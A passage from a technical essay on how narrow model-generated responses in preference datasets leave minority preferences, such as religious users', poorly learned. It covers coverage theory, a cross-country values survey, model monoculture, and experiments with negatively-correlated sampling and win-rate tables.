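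The expected share of informative pairs, 2p(1 − p), is the same for p = 0.04 and p = 0.96, so if secular users also judge 1,000 pairs, they too have about 77 informative ones. The dataset therefore measures both groups' preferences equally precisely, but the same error changes the answers religious users get much more. If the estimate is off by one standard error in either direction, religious users get a religious answer between 53% and 82% of the time, while secular users get a secular answer between 99.8% and 99.96% of the time. If the developer learns nothing and keeps the reference policy, religious users lose about eight times as much as secular users under the objective J. The coverage ratio reflects this difference because it depends on the policy each group wants.

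### Why the shortage is hard to see

The religious users' other 923 pairs still carry information about tone, length and so on. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how relevant various traits are to the comparisons in several datasets. In PRISM, which has conversations about values and demographically balanced annotators, conciseness scores 0.79, formality 0.59 and politeness 0.58. A developer who checks whether the group has supplied enough data will see 1,000 comparisons, many of them informative about some trait.

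Annotators also rarely leave a comparison blank, even when neither response suits them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents "non-attitudes", ratings that people give without any real preference. One annotator rated a minimal greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A religious user who sees two similar secular condolences will likewise pick one, and the record will look the same as if the user had cared about the choice.

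The gap also barely affects accuracy on held-out data. Suppose a reward model captures everything about religious users' taste except religiosity, and does no better than chance on the informative pairs, where a perfect model would be right 88% of the time. That is a loss of 38 percentage points on 7.68% of the pairs, which lowers overall accuracy by about 3 points. Developers could easily mistake a drop that small for noise. A larger test set from the same generator would measure the drop more precisely but would not make it bigger.

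### What the theory requires for each group

Several theoretical papers on learning from people who disagree define coverage separately for each person or group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a coefficient C_i for each annotator i, which compares the error in that person's learned reward under a target policy with the error on the data. In the standard case, C_i is at most the square root of the largest ratio between the target policy and the generator. For the two groups above, the upper bounds are √17.4 ≈ 4.2 and √1.04 ≈ 1.02.

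Suppose M annotators each make n comparisons, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of k features that everyone shares. Leaving out constants, Park and colleagues prove that person i's loss is at most of order

C_i · √( k · D / (M · n) + (k + log M) / n )

where D measures how complicated the shared features are. Everybody's comparisons help to learn the features, so the first term shrinks with the total, M · n. A person's own weights come only from that person's n comparisons. C_i multiplies both terms, so pooling data across people makes the bracket smaller but doesn't change the coverage. They also prove a lower bound that grows in proportion to the coefficient, so this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

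The theorem rests on four conditions. The model must be able to represent the true rewards, and the sample must be large enough for its averages to be reliable. The annotators' weights must be spread over all k directions, which requires diversity among people, not responses. Finally, any two sets of features that predict the same rewards on the data must nearly agree, up to a rotation, on every possible response. This last condition is the most demanding when the generator is narrow. It covers kinds of response that the data lacks, so it assumes away part of the problem.

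Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, consider groups, which they call parties, and a developer who wants one policy for all of them. The dataset must record which party made each choice. From each party's comparisons they build a separate matrix Σ_m of the differences between the two responses in a pair. The coverage coefficient is then that of the worst-covered party:

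C* = max over m of ‖ Σ_m^(−1/2) · E[φ(x, π*(x))] ‖

The loss is at most C*/√n times a factor that depends on the number of features and parties, where n is the number of comparisons from the party that supplied the fewest. This bound holds whether the developer maximises the parties' average welfare, the geometric mean of their welfare, or the welfare of the worst-off party. The data on the worst-covered party therefore limits the guarantee even when the developer maximises the average.

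If religiosity is the only feature, Σ_m is about 2p(1 − p). For a policy that always gives the religious answer, C* is then 3.6 at p = 0.04 and 1.8 at p = 0.2. Dividing C* by √n gives one over the square root of the party's number of informative pairs.

Zhong and colleagues assume that the response pairs differ in every direction of the feature space. A generator that never writes religious answers violates this condition. They note that adding a small constant to the matrix makes the mathematics work, but the constant then determines the estimate of the missing preference, as the penalty on large weights did earlier. They also assume that each party supplies many more comparisons than there are features, so a party with 1,000 comparisons doesn't meet the condition when there are 4,096 features.

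Their simulation has 24 parties and nine possible responses. In every situation, each party compares the ninth response with each of the other eight. Learning the parties' rewards jointly beats both pooling and learning each reward separately, which shows the value of keeping party labels when coverage is complete. The simulation doesn't test what happens when responses are missing.

Another version of the method uses no rewards and instead records how often each party prefers one response to another. If a party never compared two responses, the method enters a zero, the same value it enters for a party that is evenly split between them. The method also subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, whose size depends on the party that compared the two responses least often. If one party never compared them, the allowance is as large as if no party had.

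*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of good coverage. Its bound on a user's loss is of order √(d/λ), where d is the number of features and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, which measures how much information the data contains in the direction it covers least. The total number of comparisons affects the bound only through λ. If a user has judged 77 pairs that differ in religiosity and 500 that differ in warmth, another 10,000 pairs about warmth would not change λ.

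Liu and colleagues pool each user's data with that of similar users, and weak coverage makes it harder to tell who is similar. As in the earlier example, two people who disagree only about religion look identical if every response is secular. To guard against such mistakes, their algorithm widens the uncertainty around each user's estimated preferences when λ is small. They also prove that when a large dataset covers all but a few directions well, a comparison chosen to test those directions can be worth up to d ordinary ones. But the algorithm can only choose from the available responses, so it can't test the disagreement about religion unless one of them is religious.

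*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) gives an algorithm with a guarantee that holds for every group at once, including groups that overlap. The algorithm uses one comparison from each user, and the formula for a group's error depends on how many of its members took part, with no coverage ratio. The ratio is absent because the algorithm controls which responses users compare. Each prompt has a fixed list of m responses, and the algorithm either draws a pair uniformly from the list or pairs a response from the current policy with one drawn uniformly from the rest. If the list has four responses and one is religious, half of the six possible pairs are informative about religion. Under uniform sampling, a thousand religious users would then judge about 500 informative pairs instead of 77.

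The algorithm does not address responses missing from the list. Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's outcome with the best fixed mix of the listed responses. If all four listed responses are secular, religious users can have a perfect score without ever seeing an answer they would have liked. The same limit applies to their test on human data, in which respondents rated the same four coffees. Under the algorithm, the worst-off group could have gained 8% from its best fixed mix, compared with 28% under a method that ignores groups. Neither figure accounts for other coffees that respondents might have preferred.

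### The argument and its hard cases

The reasoning so far comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The group prefers a distinct kind of response.
2. The generator rarely writes that kind.
3. Choices reveal the preference only when annotators compare that kind with another.
4. Therefore the developer learns the preference poorly, and the tuned model serves the group badly.

Groups that differ only in the strength of their preference challenge the first premise. Suppose one group values a religious answer by 2β and another by 4β. At p = 0.04 their coverage ratios are 5.9 and 17.4, but both groups rank the two kinds of answer the same way, so each group's comparisons help show which kind the other prefers. If both groups prefer secular answers, both have good coverage however strong their preferences are. A large gap in coverage therefore requires that the groups prefer different kinds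 of answer, or that one of them has almost no preference.

Strength is also hard to learn for a reason unrelated to the generator. Someone who picks the religious answer every time may like it slightly more or vastly more. Choices show how much people care only as long as they are noisy, and Brodkey and colleagues put a number on the loss. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and let b measure how reliably choices follow them. In the worst case, the best fixed mix of responses can be better than the learned policy by a factor of

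(b/2) · (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

even with unlimited comparisons. The factor is 1.08 for b = 1 and 5 for b = 10. They prove that no method can guarantee a better one when the developer knows nothing useful about the users. More varied responses would not help here, because the missing information is about intensity.

A group that prefers what the generator already writes can be served well even when the data reveals little about its preferences. Secular users have as few informative pairs as religious users, and if the generator never writes a religious answer, nobody can learn from the data that secular users would dislike one. They are still well served because the untuned model already gives them what they want. Poor learning therefore harms a group only when the default is also wrong for it. This can change for secular users if the developer later uses the same comparisons to tune a new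 model that often gives religious answers, because the data will do little to make that model give them secular ones.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because a group's other choices may help predict the missing one. In the models of Zhong and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, a few underlying traits produce all of a person's preferences. If people who like answers centred on family also tend to like religious ones, a group's choices about family can help predict its choices about religion. The group then needs few informative pairs of its own, provided that other groups have compared religious and secular answers often enough to establish the connection. The premise is therefore too strong for a single group, but it holds for the dataset as a whole, because under these models someone must have made the comparison. The prediction also depends on the assumed connection,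 so it will be wrong for a group that values family but dislikes religious condolences.

In the last case, the annotators who share the generator's leaning are a minority. Suppose secular users judge 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs and religious users judge the other 9,000, with p still at 0.04. Religious users have 691 informative pairs, nine times as many as secular users, so their preference can be estimated three times as precisely. Yet their coverage ratio is still 17.4, and secular users' is still 1.04. If the developer fits a separate reward for each group, religious users get a religious answer between 64% and 74% of the time, allowing for one standard error, while secular users get a secular answer at least 99.8% of the time.

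This case may be common, since Zhang and colleagues found that the English responses of 21 models match only 41% of people's preferences. Coverage therefore can't be inferred from a table of annotator demographics. Wu and Bodhwani similarly consider demographic labels useful for defining and auditing a population, but not for assuming that its members share one view. Secular members of a mostly religious community may have excellent coverage while their neighbours have very little, and an average for the community would hide the difference.

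## How narrow model responses are compared with what people prefer

The examples so far assumed that some group prefers a kind of response that the generator rarely writes. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure both what people prefer and what models write. Zhang and colleagues did both on the same prompts, with 15,000 people in five countries and 21 language models, and concluded that people's preferences vary much more than the models' responses. Their evidence that models rarely write certain kinds of response is fairly strong, but their evidence about people is weaker because each person's score is based on only a few choices.

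### Two dimensions of values

The study describes values along two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. It asks, for example, how important God is in a person's life, whether abortion is ever justifiable and how proud people are of their country. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind the answers to many questions, and found two that explain much of the variation between countries:

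- Traditional to secular-rational values. The traditional end stresses religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. The secular-rational end puts less weight on these and more on reason and individual autonomy.
- Survival to self-expression values. The survival end stresses economic and physical security, and goes with low trust and tolerance. The self-expression end stresses environmental protection, tolerance, gender equality and having a say in decisions.

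Zhang and colleagues argue that a preference dataset should at least reveal preferences on dimensions as broad as these two axes, so failing to do so would be a serious problem. They don't claim that the two axes capture everything people care about.

Responses to everyday prompts often differ only mildly. For a three-day trip to New York, the survival response recommends famous landmarks and well-known restaurants and advises against unfamiliar neighbourhoods, while the self-expression response suggests underground music venues in Brooklyn. When a tired user asks about skipping exercise, the traditional response encourages them to push through, while the secular-rational one gives them permission to rest. Most of the traditional responses in the study praise diligence, duty or respect for elders, and few mention religion. Counting traditional responses therefore doesn't show how many are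 religious, and religious responses may well be rarer.

### How the survey worked

Zhang and colleagues began with a pilot of about 200 people in each country. Participants judged responses to ten prompts, could describe a better answer if none suited them, and wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers considered four value dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles, and found that the two Inglehart-Welzel axes best distinguished people's preferences.

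For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 prompts, such as requests for writing help, recipes, travel tips and personal advice, and each person saw 20 of them, chosen at random.

Each prompt had four responses, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta. The model wrote the default response when asked only for a short answer. The researchers picked the other three from responses it wrote when asked to reflect different values. Usually, two of these reflected opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced. The published list has 18 prompts on the traditional dimension and 24 on the survival dimension. The main analysis excludes the remaining 18, which concern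 the other two dimensions.

A secular-rational choice scores 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. The survival axis works the same way, with self-expression scoring 1. A person's position on each axis is the average score of their choices on that axis. In all five countries, people's positions formed a single cluster around the balanced point, and a substantial share of people fell clearly inside each of the four quadrants.

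### What the models wrote

The 21 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Gemini and Llama. Each model answered every prompt 20 times at temperature one. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the balanced response that people had seen. For example, an answer scored 1 if GPT-4o judged it more secular-rational than the balanced response and 0 if it judged it more traditional.

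In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each axis and found that 41% of people scored at or above both minimums. This measure can count too many people as matched because it sets no maximum. Someone who always chose the most secular and most expressive responses would count even if no model scored that high.

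Candidate sets for preference data typically contain four responses. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets this size contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival response. People's choices from a set can reveal a preference on an axis only if the responses differ on that axis, so at most 15% of the sets can contrast a traditional response with another kind. The true share would be lower if some sets contained four traditional responses, since those sets count towards the 15% but contain no contrast.

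Changing the language made more difference than raising the temperature, which did not steadily increase the share of sets with these values. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way as in English, but less strongly. In Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival responses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's English introduction to a paper on Wikipedia stresses civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi introduction stresses free access, neutrality and saving time. A Hindi dataset may therefore contain more informative pairs on these axes than an English one from the same model.

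Judging errors and the choice of prompts could both exaggerate the lean. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–84% of comparisons on the traditional axis and 88–91% on the survival axis. If it missed one traditional response in five, and responses within a set were independent, the true figure would be about 18% instead of 15%, a small difference. The choice of prompts is harder to correct for. The researchers picked each prompt's value dimension partly because the default Llama response aligned with it, so these prompts may show the lean more clearly than a random sample of requests would.

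The judge also had to choose a side unless its two readings of a pair came out exactly even, so a response only slightly more expressive than the balanced one scored a full 1. The researchers' own labels for the default Llama responses suggest that this matters more on the survival axis. On the traditional axis, the researchers labeled the default secular-rational for at least 13 of the 18 prompts. On the survival axis, they labeled it self-expression for only 4 of the 24 prompts, balanced for 8 and survival for 2, while the other 10 labels name a different dimension or are missing. The shortage of traditional responses is therefore better established than the shortage of survival ones.

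Llama can write such responses, and it wrote the traditional and survival responses in the survey when the researchers asked for them. It seldom does so by default, so independent sampling rarely collects them. Negatively-correlated sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, relies on the model's ability to write these responses when asked.

### Whether chance could produce the spread in people's scores

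People in the survey chose the default response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among four responses would give 25%. The main analysis drops every case where someone chose the default. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so keeping it would have given people two options on one side and one on the other.

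This leaves very few choices per person. Someone who sees 20 of the 60 prompts sees about six on the traditional axis and eight on the survival axis. In the United States, if people chose the default equally often on every kind of prompt, about 2.3 choices per person remained on the traditional axis and 3.1 on the survival axis. Averages of two or three choices would vary widely from person to person even if nobody had stable values.

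Zhang and colleagues do not compare their results with chance, but their published counts allow a rough calculation. If people picked at random among the three other responses whenever they passed over the default, then with two scored choices, one person in nine would score 0 (thoroughly traditional) and one in nine would score 1 (thoroughly secular). The scores would still form a single cluster around the balanced point, as they do in the survey.

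The same calculation gives the share of random choosers who would be at or above the midpoint on both axes. The probability of reaching the midpoint on one axis is (1 + t)/2, where t is the probability that the choices average exactly to the midpoint. For the axis with two choices, t is 1/3 and the probability is 0.667. For the axis with three, t is 7/27 and the probability is 0.630. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 42%.

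| Country | Default chosen | Choices left, traditional axis | Choices left, survival axis | Random choosers at or above both midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 42% |
| Italy | 53% | 2.8 | 3.8 | 39% |
| France | 51% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 39% |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 39% |
| India | 35% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 37% |

The last column, which rounds the number of choices to the nearest whole number, is close to the 41% that Zhang and colleagues report, though the comparison depends on where the lowest model scores lie. The models' scores fall almost entirely in the upper quadrant, which suggests minimums at the midpoint or slightly below. For an American with two and three choices, any minimum between one third and one half gives the same 42%, because no score can fall between those values. If both minimums were just above the midpoint, everyone with an exactly balanced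 score would drop out, and the share of random choosers would fall to about 12%, too low for chance to explain the 41%.

The contrast between scattered people and tightly grouped models is also affected by how many responses each score averages. A model's score averages 18 responses on one axis and 24 on the other, while a person's averages two to five. Even if models and Americans chose in the same random way, the models' scores would be about three times as concentrated. However, averaging cannot explain why the models cluster in one quadrant, since random choices would centre them on the midpoint. The evidence that models lean one way is therefore stronger than the evidence that people vary more than models.

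Nearly all of the variation was within countries, although Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences between countries on the same axes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday prompts are not political enough to reveal national differences. Random choices could also explain the result, because they would produce much the same distribution in every country. In either case, a person's country does little to predict which of these responses they will choose, so nationality would be a poor way for a developer to define groups when checking coverage.

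These calculations show that the published distribution would look much the same if people had chosen at random, although they don't establish that people did. If the choices reflected real differences in values, someone who picked a traditional response to one prompt would be more likely than others to pick one again. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison between two halves of each person's choices, which could detect even a weak tendency of this kind with 15,000 participants.

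Keeping the default choices in the analysis adds data, but the results are still inconclusive. Preferences then lean towards self-expression, although many people in every country still score on the survival side, and the traditional axis remains balanced. The default's popularity is also hard to interpret. Many people may be content with what models already write, as secular users were in the earlier examples, or they may have disliked the alternatives. Some of these are odd, such as a response that calls changing a flat tyre a meditative process and one about mitochondria that credits a divine hand.

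Americans passed over the default 39% of the time, but this doesn't prove that they wanted something else. If half of all answers were random and the other half always went to the default, people would pass it over about 38% of the time.

### What people ask for in their own words

A survey that offers fixed responses cannot show what people would have written themselves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) avoids this limit by analysing short texts in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI system should behave. The texts come from PRISM, the values dataset mentioned earlier, whose organisers asked participants to write two to five sentences before anyone analysed which responses they preferred.

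Participants wanted widely different things from models. About 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. Participants also made opposite requests about how human a model should seem and how strictly its safety rules should limit it. Many distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, but a choice between two responses does not record that distinction.

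The participants' written texts are better evidence of real disagreement than the spread of survey scores, because picking answers at random can't produce a written request for stricter rules or for fewer. However, all participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. They wrote 40 words on average, so the texts show what came to mind first, and someone who doesn't mention politeness may still want it. Deciding which values a text expresses also takes judgment. Two human coders reached an agreement of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

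The study does not place people on the Inglehart-Welzel axes either, so it does not show how many of them would want more traditional responses. It supports the premise that people want different things from a model, but does not establish how large each group is or how badly current responses serve it.

### Sameness across models

Zhang and colleagues found little variety of values across their 21 models, so a developer who uses many models may still not get varied responses. They call this lack of variety an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that different models produce the same kinds of result. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had used the term in 2021 for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

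In an earlier paper, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) tested whether models narrow the material they learn from. They defined generative monoculture as output that is less diverse than the source data for the same task. They found it in both text and code, and had difficulty reducing it. However, they could not examine the models' full training data, and the result depends on which attributes of a text a researcher chooses to measure.

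*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how similar models' answers to open-ended requests are. The researchers collected a dataset, Infinity-Chat, of 26,070 real requests with no single right answer, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature one. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with identical embeddings scoring 1.

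The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Some shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

High similarity between answers is hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Two answers about iPhone cases will resemble each other whatever ideas they express. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded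 0.8 two to three times as often. So part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, but a real effect remains.

Neither study collected answers from people. If most people would also compare time to a river, models that do so are no narrower than their users. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* partly addresses this by comparing model responses with source data, though for different tasks and older models.

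Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and many others appeared less often. Many answers offered several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the models. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, a river appeared in 85.1%.

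Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers to this prompt about time, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of answers from 43 of their models mentioned rivers and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. They also tested eleven other topics, and answers about time were among the least varied, so rates this high are not typical.

At a rate of 85%, if four single-metaphor answers came independently from this pool, about 52% of sets would contain only rivers (0.851⁴ ≈ 0.52). Preference data from those sets could not show that someone dislikes the image. The other images do occur, but rarely, so more sampling or a different prompt can bring them out. It is less clear that each model would produce them on its own, since so many came from a few models that listed several options.

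Metaphors and word overlap reveal little about values. Two condolences may share most of their words even though only one mentions God, and two secular condolences may share hardly any. The recent measurements show that models still repeat one another in 2026, but not whether the newest ones also lean towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before. The results still apply to existing datasets built from those models' responses, whatever newer models write.

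Jiang and colleagues also collected judgments from 25 human annotators for each example. Annotators often split when the two responses were of similar overall quality. Scores from reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided annotators. As in the survey, the splits may reflect different tastes, or only that the responses were about equally good. If they reflect different tastes, sampling more varied responses will not be enough as long as a single score represents everyone, because of the averaging problem described earlier.

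### Where the sameness may come from

Researchers have not established why models give such similar responses. Pretraining may be one cause, since developers use overlapping collections of text. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and contamination by text that other models wrote, but note that companies do not disclose enough about their training for anyone to test this. Pretraining on the same text could explain why models resemble one another, but it does not by itself explain why their output is narrower than that text.

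Tuning could make a model's responses narrower than people's preferences, because a weak KL penalty turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in frequency. Suppose a pretrained model gives a religious condolence 10% of the time, and a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices scores it 0.2 below a secular one. This gap means that annotators picked the secular condolence only 55% of the time. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a religious condolence by e⁻², so this slight preference cuts its share from 10% to 1.5%.

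A slight preference among annotators for familiar phrasing would have the same effect as a slight preference for secular answers, even if nobody disliked the alternatives. In some datasets, the annotators are also few and unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpful and harmless responses had 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the comparisons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that developers have often relied on crowdworkers, technology workers and students.

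The arithmetic shows only that tuning could produce the lean. Measuring the same model on the same prompts before and after tuning would separate the effect of tuning from that of pretraining. Two findings from the 21-model study are consistent with a large role for tuning. Models can write traditional responses when asked, so they still have the necessary knowledge. The lean is also weaker outside English, and almost all open preference data is in English. But pretraining text also differs between languages, so either tuning or pretraining could explain the change in Hindi.

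When a model's responses lean a certain way, using them as training data can spread that lean to other models. In half of the preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, the response treated as better comes from Qwen 3 32B. Training on such pairs makes one developer's model respond more like another's. If the tuned model then writes the candidate responses for a later dataset, annotators will see the same tendencies again.

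## Experiments that change only the responses and measure what is learned

If narrow responses keep a dataset from revealing a preference, replacing them with more varied ones should make that preference learnable, even with the same prompts, annotator and tuning method. Zhang and colleagues tested this for both ends of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. Models tuned on ordinary samples from a single model mostly moved little towards the target value, while most of those tuned on deliberately varied responses from that same model moved much further. The annotator was GPT-4o, so the experiments show whether a dataset can convey the preference of a judge that considers only one value. There is less evidence from human choices, and it comes from less controlled comparisons.

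### Negatively-correlated sampling

Temperature sampling draws each response independently, so the fourth is as likely as the first to be the model's usual answer. Negatively-correlated sampling generates the responses as a set, so that including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

Zhang and colleagues do this by prompting a model to write, in a single output, four responses that "represent diverse values". The prompt doesn't name any values. Each response starts with a marker so that a program can separate them. The model chooses each word based on the text so far, so each response after the first depends on the earlier ones, and the instruction pushes it to differ from them.

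In the earlier example of a user who is procrastinating and wants to chat, GPT-4o's four independent answers were very similar. With the new prompt, one response offered to talk through the task the user was avoiding. Another suggested starting with five minutes of work, and a third said that slowing down to enjoy a conversation is valuable in itself.

The prompt also makes rare values more common overall. If a model gives a traditional response 4% of the time, at most 16% of sets of four can contain one, even if no set contains two. On the survey's everyday prompts, 60% of the negatively-correlated sets contained a traditional response, so at least 15% of the responses were traditional. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the higher rate rather than the negative correlation, and the experiments do not separate the two.

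### How the experiments worked

Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts of conversations in PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and ignored the original human choices. They then built three datasets that differ in who wrote the responses:

- One model, temperature sampling: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers each prompt four times independently, at temperature one.
- Twenty-one models: these are PRISM's original responses, also sampled at temperature one. This pool is not the same as the 21 models compared with the survey, some of which came out after PRISM.
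- One model, negatively-correlated sampling: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes four responses at once using the prompt above.

GPT-4o acted as the annotator. For a given target value, such as traditional values, it compared every pair of responses in a set and judged which one expressed the value more, or whether both expressed it equally. It compared each pair in both orders, and if the two judgments disagreed, the pair counted as a tie. The response with the best total became the winner and the others became losers. Ties for first place were broken arbitrarily.

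This annotator always applies the same single criterion, so disagreement between annotators cannot explain a failure to learn. Lack of data is also unlikely to explain it, since DPO had about 14,750 comparison pairs from each four-response dataset.

The researchers tried four ways of learning from the choices:

- In-context examples: the model's instructions include ten training prompts with their winning responses and tell it to personalise its answers to match. Its weights stay the same.
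- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): training makes the winning responses more probable and ignores the losers.
- DPO: after SFT, the model trains on pairs of winners and losers.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO): after SFT, the model writes four new responses to each prompt, and the judge compares each with a random response from the dataset. Training favours those that score above the average of the four.

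They used each method on 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, for each of the four target values. The tuned and original models then answered the test prompts, and the same judge compared their answers. A win for the tuned model counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If tuning changed nothing, neither model's answers would be consistently more traditional than the other's, and the win rate would be about 0.5. A lower figure means the tuned model moved away from the target.

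### What the models learned

Each cell in the table gives the win rate of the 8B model, then that of the 70B model.

| Target value | Method | One model, temperature | 21 models, temperature | One model, negatively-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | In-context | 0.490 / 0.505 | 0.511 / 0.516 | 0.525 / 0.585 |
| | SFT | 0.495 / 0.502 | 0.563 / 0.541 | 0.696 / 0.708 |
| | DPO | 0.489 / 0.498 | 0.563 / 0.529 | 0.812 / 0.816 |
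| | GRPO | 0.512 / 0.616 | 0.583 / 0.589 | 0.827 / 0.794 |
| Secular-rational | In-context | 0.503 / 0.502 | 0.502 / 0.504 | 0.538 / 0.562 |
| | SFT | 0.513 / 0.497 | 0.499 / 0.506 | 0.570 / 0.553 |
| | DPO | 0.528 / 0.510 | 0.527 / 0.519 | 0.701 / 0.640 |
| | GRPO | 0.519 / 0.486 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.644 / 0.546 |
| Survival | In-context | 0.401 / 0.433 | 0.494 / 0.523 | 0.428 / 0.530 |
| | SFT | 0.469 / 0.522 | 0.614 / 0.600 | 0.739 / 0.784 |
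| | DPO | 0.509 / 0.581 | 0.616 / 0.600 | 0.808 / 0.852 |
| | GRPO | 0.492 / 0.573 | 0.650 / 0.600 | 0.796 / 0.884 |
| Self-expression | In-context | 0.609 / 0.577 | 0.545 / 0.562 | 0.770 / 0.862 |
| | SFT | 0.568 / 0.512 | 0.523 / 0.536 | 0.771 / 0.703 |
| | DPO | 0.676 / 0.590 | 0.632 / 0.615 | 0.958 / 0.871 |
| | GRPO | 0.570 / 0.433 | 0.538 / 0.501 | 0.877 / 0.637 |

Negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. Responses from 21 models usually did better than temperature samples from one model when the target was traditional or survival values, but much worse than varied responses from one model.

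Many of the comparisons behind these figures are ties. With no ties, a win rate near 0.5 over 608 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.02. For DPO towards traditional values on the 8B model, the published standard errors are 0.005 for the single-model temperature samples, 0.007 for the 21 models and 0.010 for the negatively-correlated samples. If each prompt gave one comparison, the judge saw a difference on about 6%, 13% and 63% of prompts, respectively. The win rate of 0.812 would then mean that the tuned model was more traditional on roughly 63% of prompts and tied on nearly all the rest.

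If ties are as common within the temperature-sampled training sets, the arbitrary tie-break picks most of the winners. Pairs decided this way provide no information about traditional values, however many there are.

SFT alone raised the 8B model's traditional win rate to 0.696. SFT doesn't use the losing responses, so much of the improvement comes from having good examples of traditional answers to imitate. DPO, which also uses the losing responses, added the rest.

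### Results that do not fit the pattern

Gains for secular-rational values are often small. The original models already give mostly secular answers, which leaves less room for change. Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuned win rates with negatively-correlated samples as around 70–90%, but only one of the six secular-rational results reaches 70%.

Negatively-correlated samples came first in every combination except in-context steering of the 8B model towards survival values. There, they gave a win rate of 0.428, compared with 0.494 for the 21 models. The results for the opposite target suggest an explanation other than the obvious one, that the more varied responses taught the model less about survival values.

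When the responses were temperature samples from one model, examples chosen for self-expression gave a self-expression win rate of 0.609. Examples chosen for survival gave a survival win rate of 0.401, equivalent to a self-expression win rate of 0.599, so the model became more self-expressive by almost the same amount with either set of examples. The instruction to personalise its answers may have caused this, since the 70B model shifted in the same way.

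Taking the gap between the results for opposite targets removes this shared shift and measures how much the choices mattered. For in-context steering of the 8B model on the survival axis, the gap is 0.010 with one model's temperature samples, 0.039 with responses from the 21 models and 0.198 with negatively-correlated samples. So the model learned more from negatively-correlated samples even in the exceptional case. They also produce the largest gap in all 16 such comparisons across methods, model sizes and axes.

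By the same measure, temperature samples are sometimes useful. When the 8B model is trained with DPO on temperature samples from one model, the gap is 0.017 on the traditional axis but 0.185 on the survival axis. This fits the earlier finding that sets of temperature samples contain a survival response about twice as often as a traditional one.

GRPO is the clearest exception for traditional values. With temperature samples from one model as the responses, it raised the 70B model's win rate to 0.616, while DPO left it at 0.498. But under GRPO the judge also scores new responses during training, so learning does not depend only on those in the dataset. If the model occasionally writes a traditional answer, GRPO can reward it and make such answers more common. This run also had an unusually weak KL penalty, which let the model move further from its starting point.

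### How well the design isolates the responses

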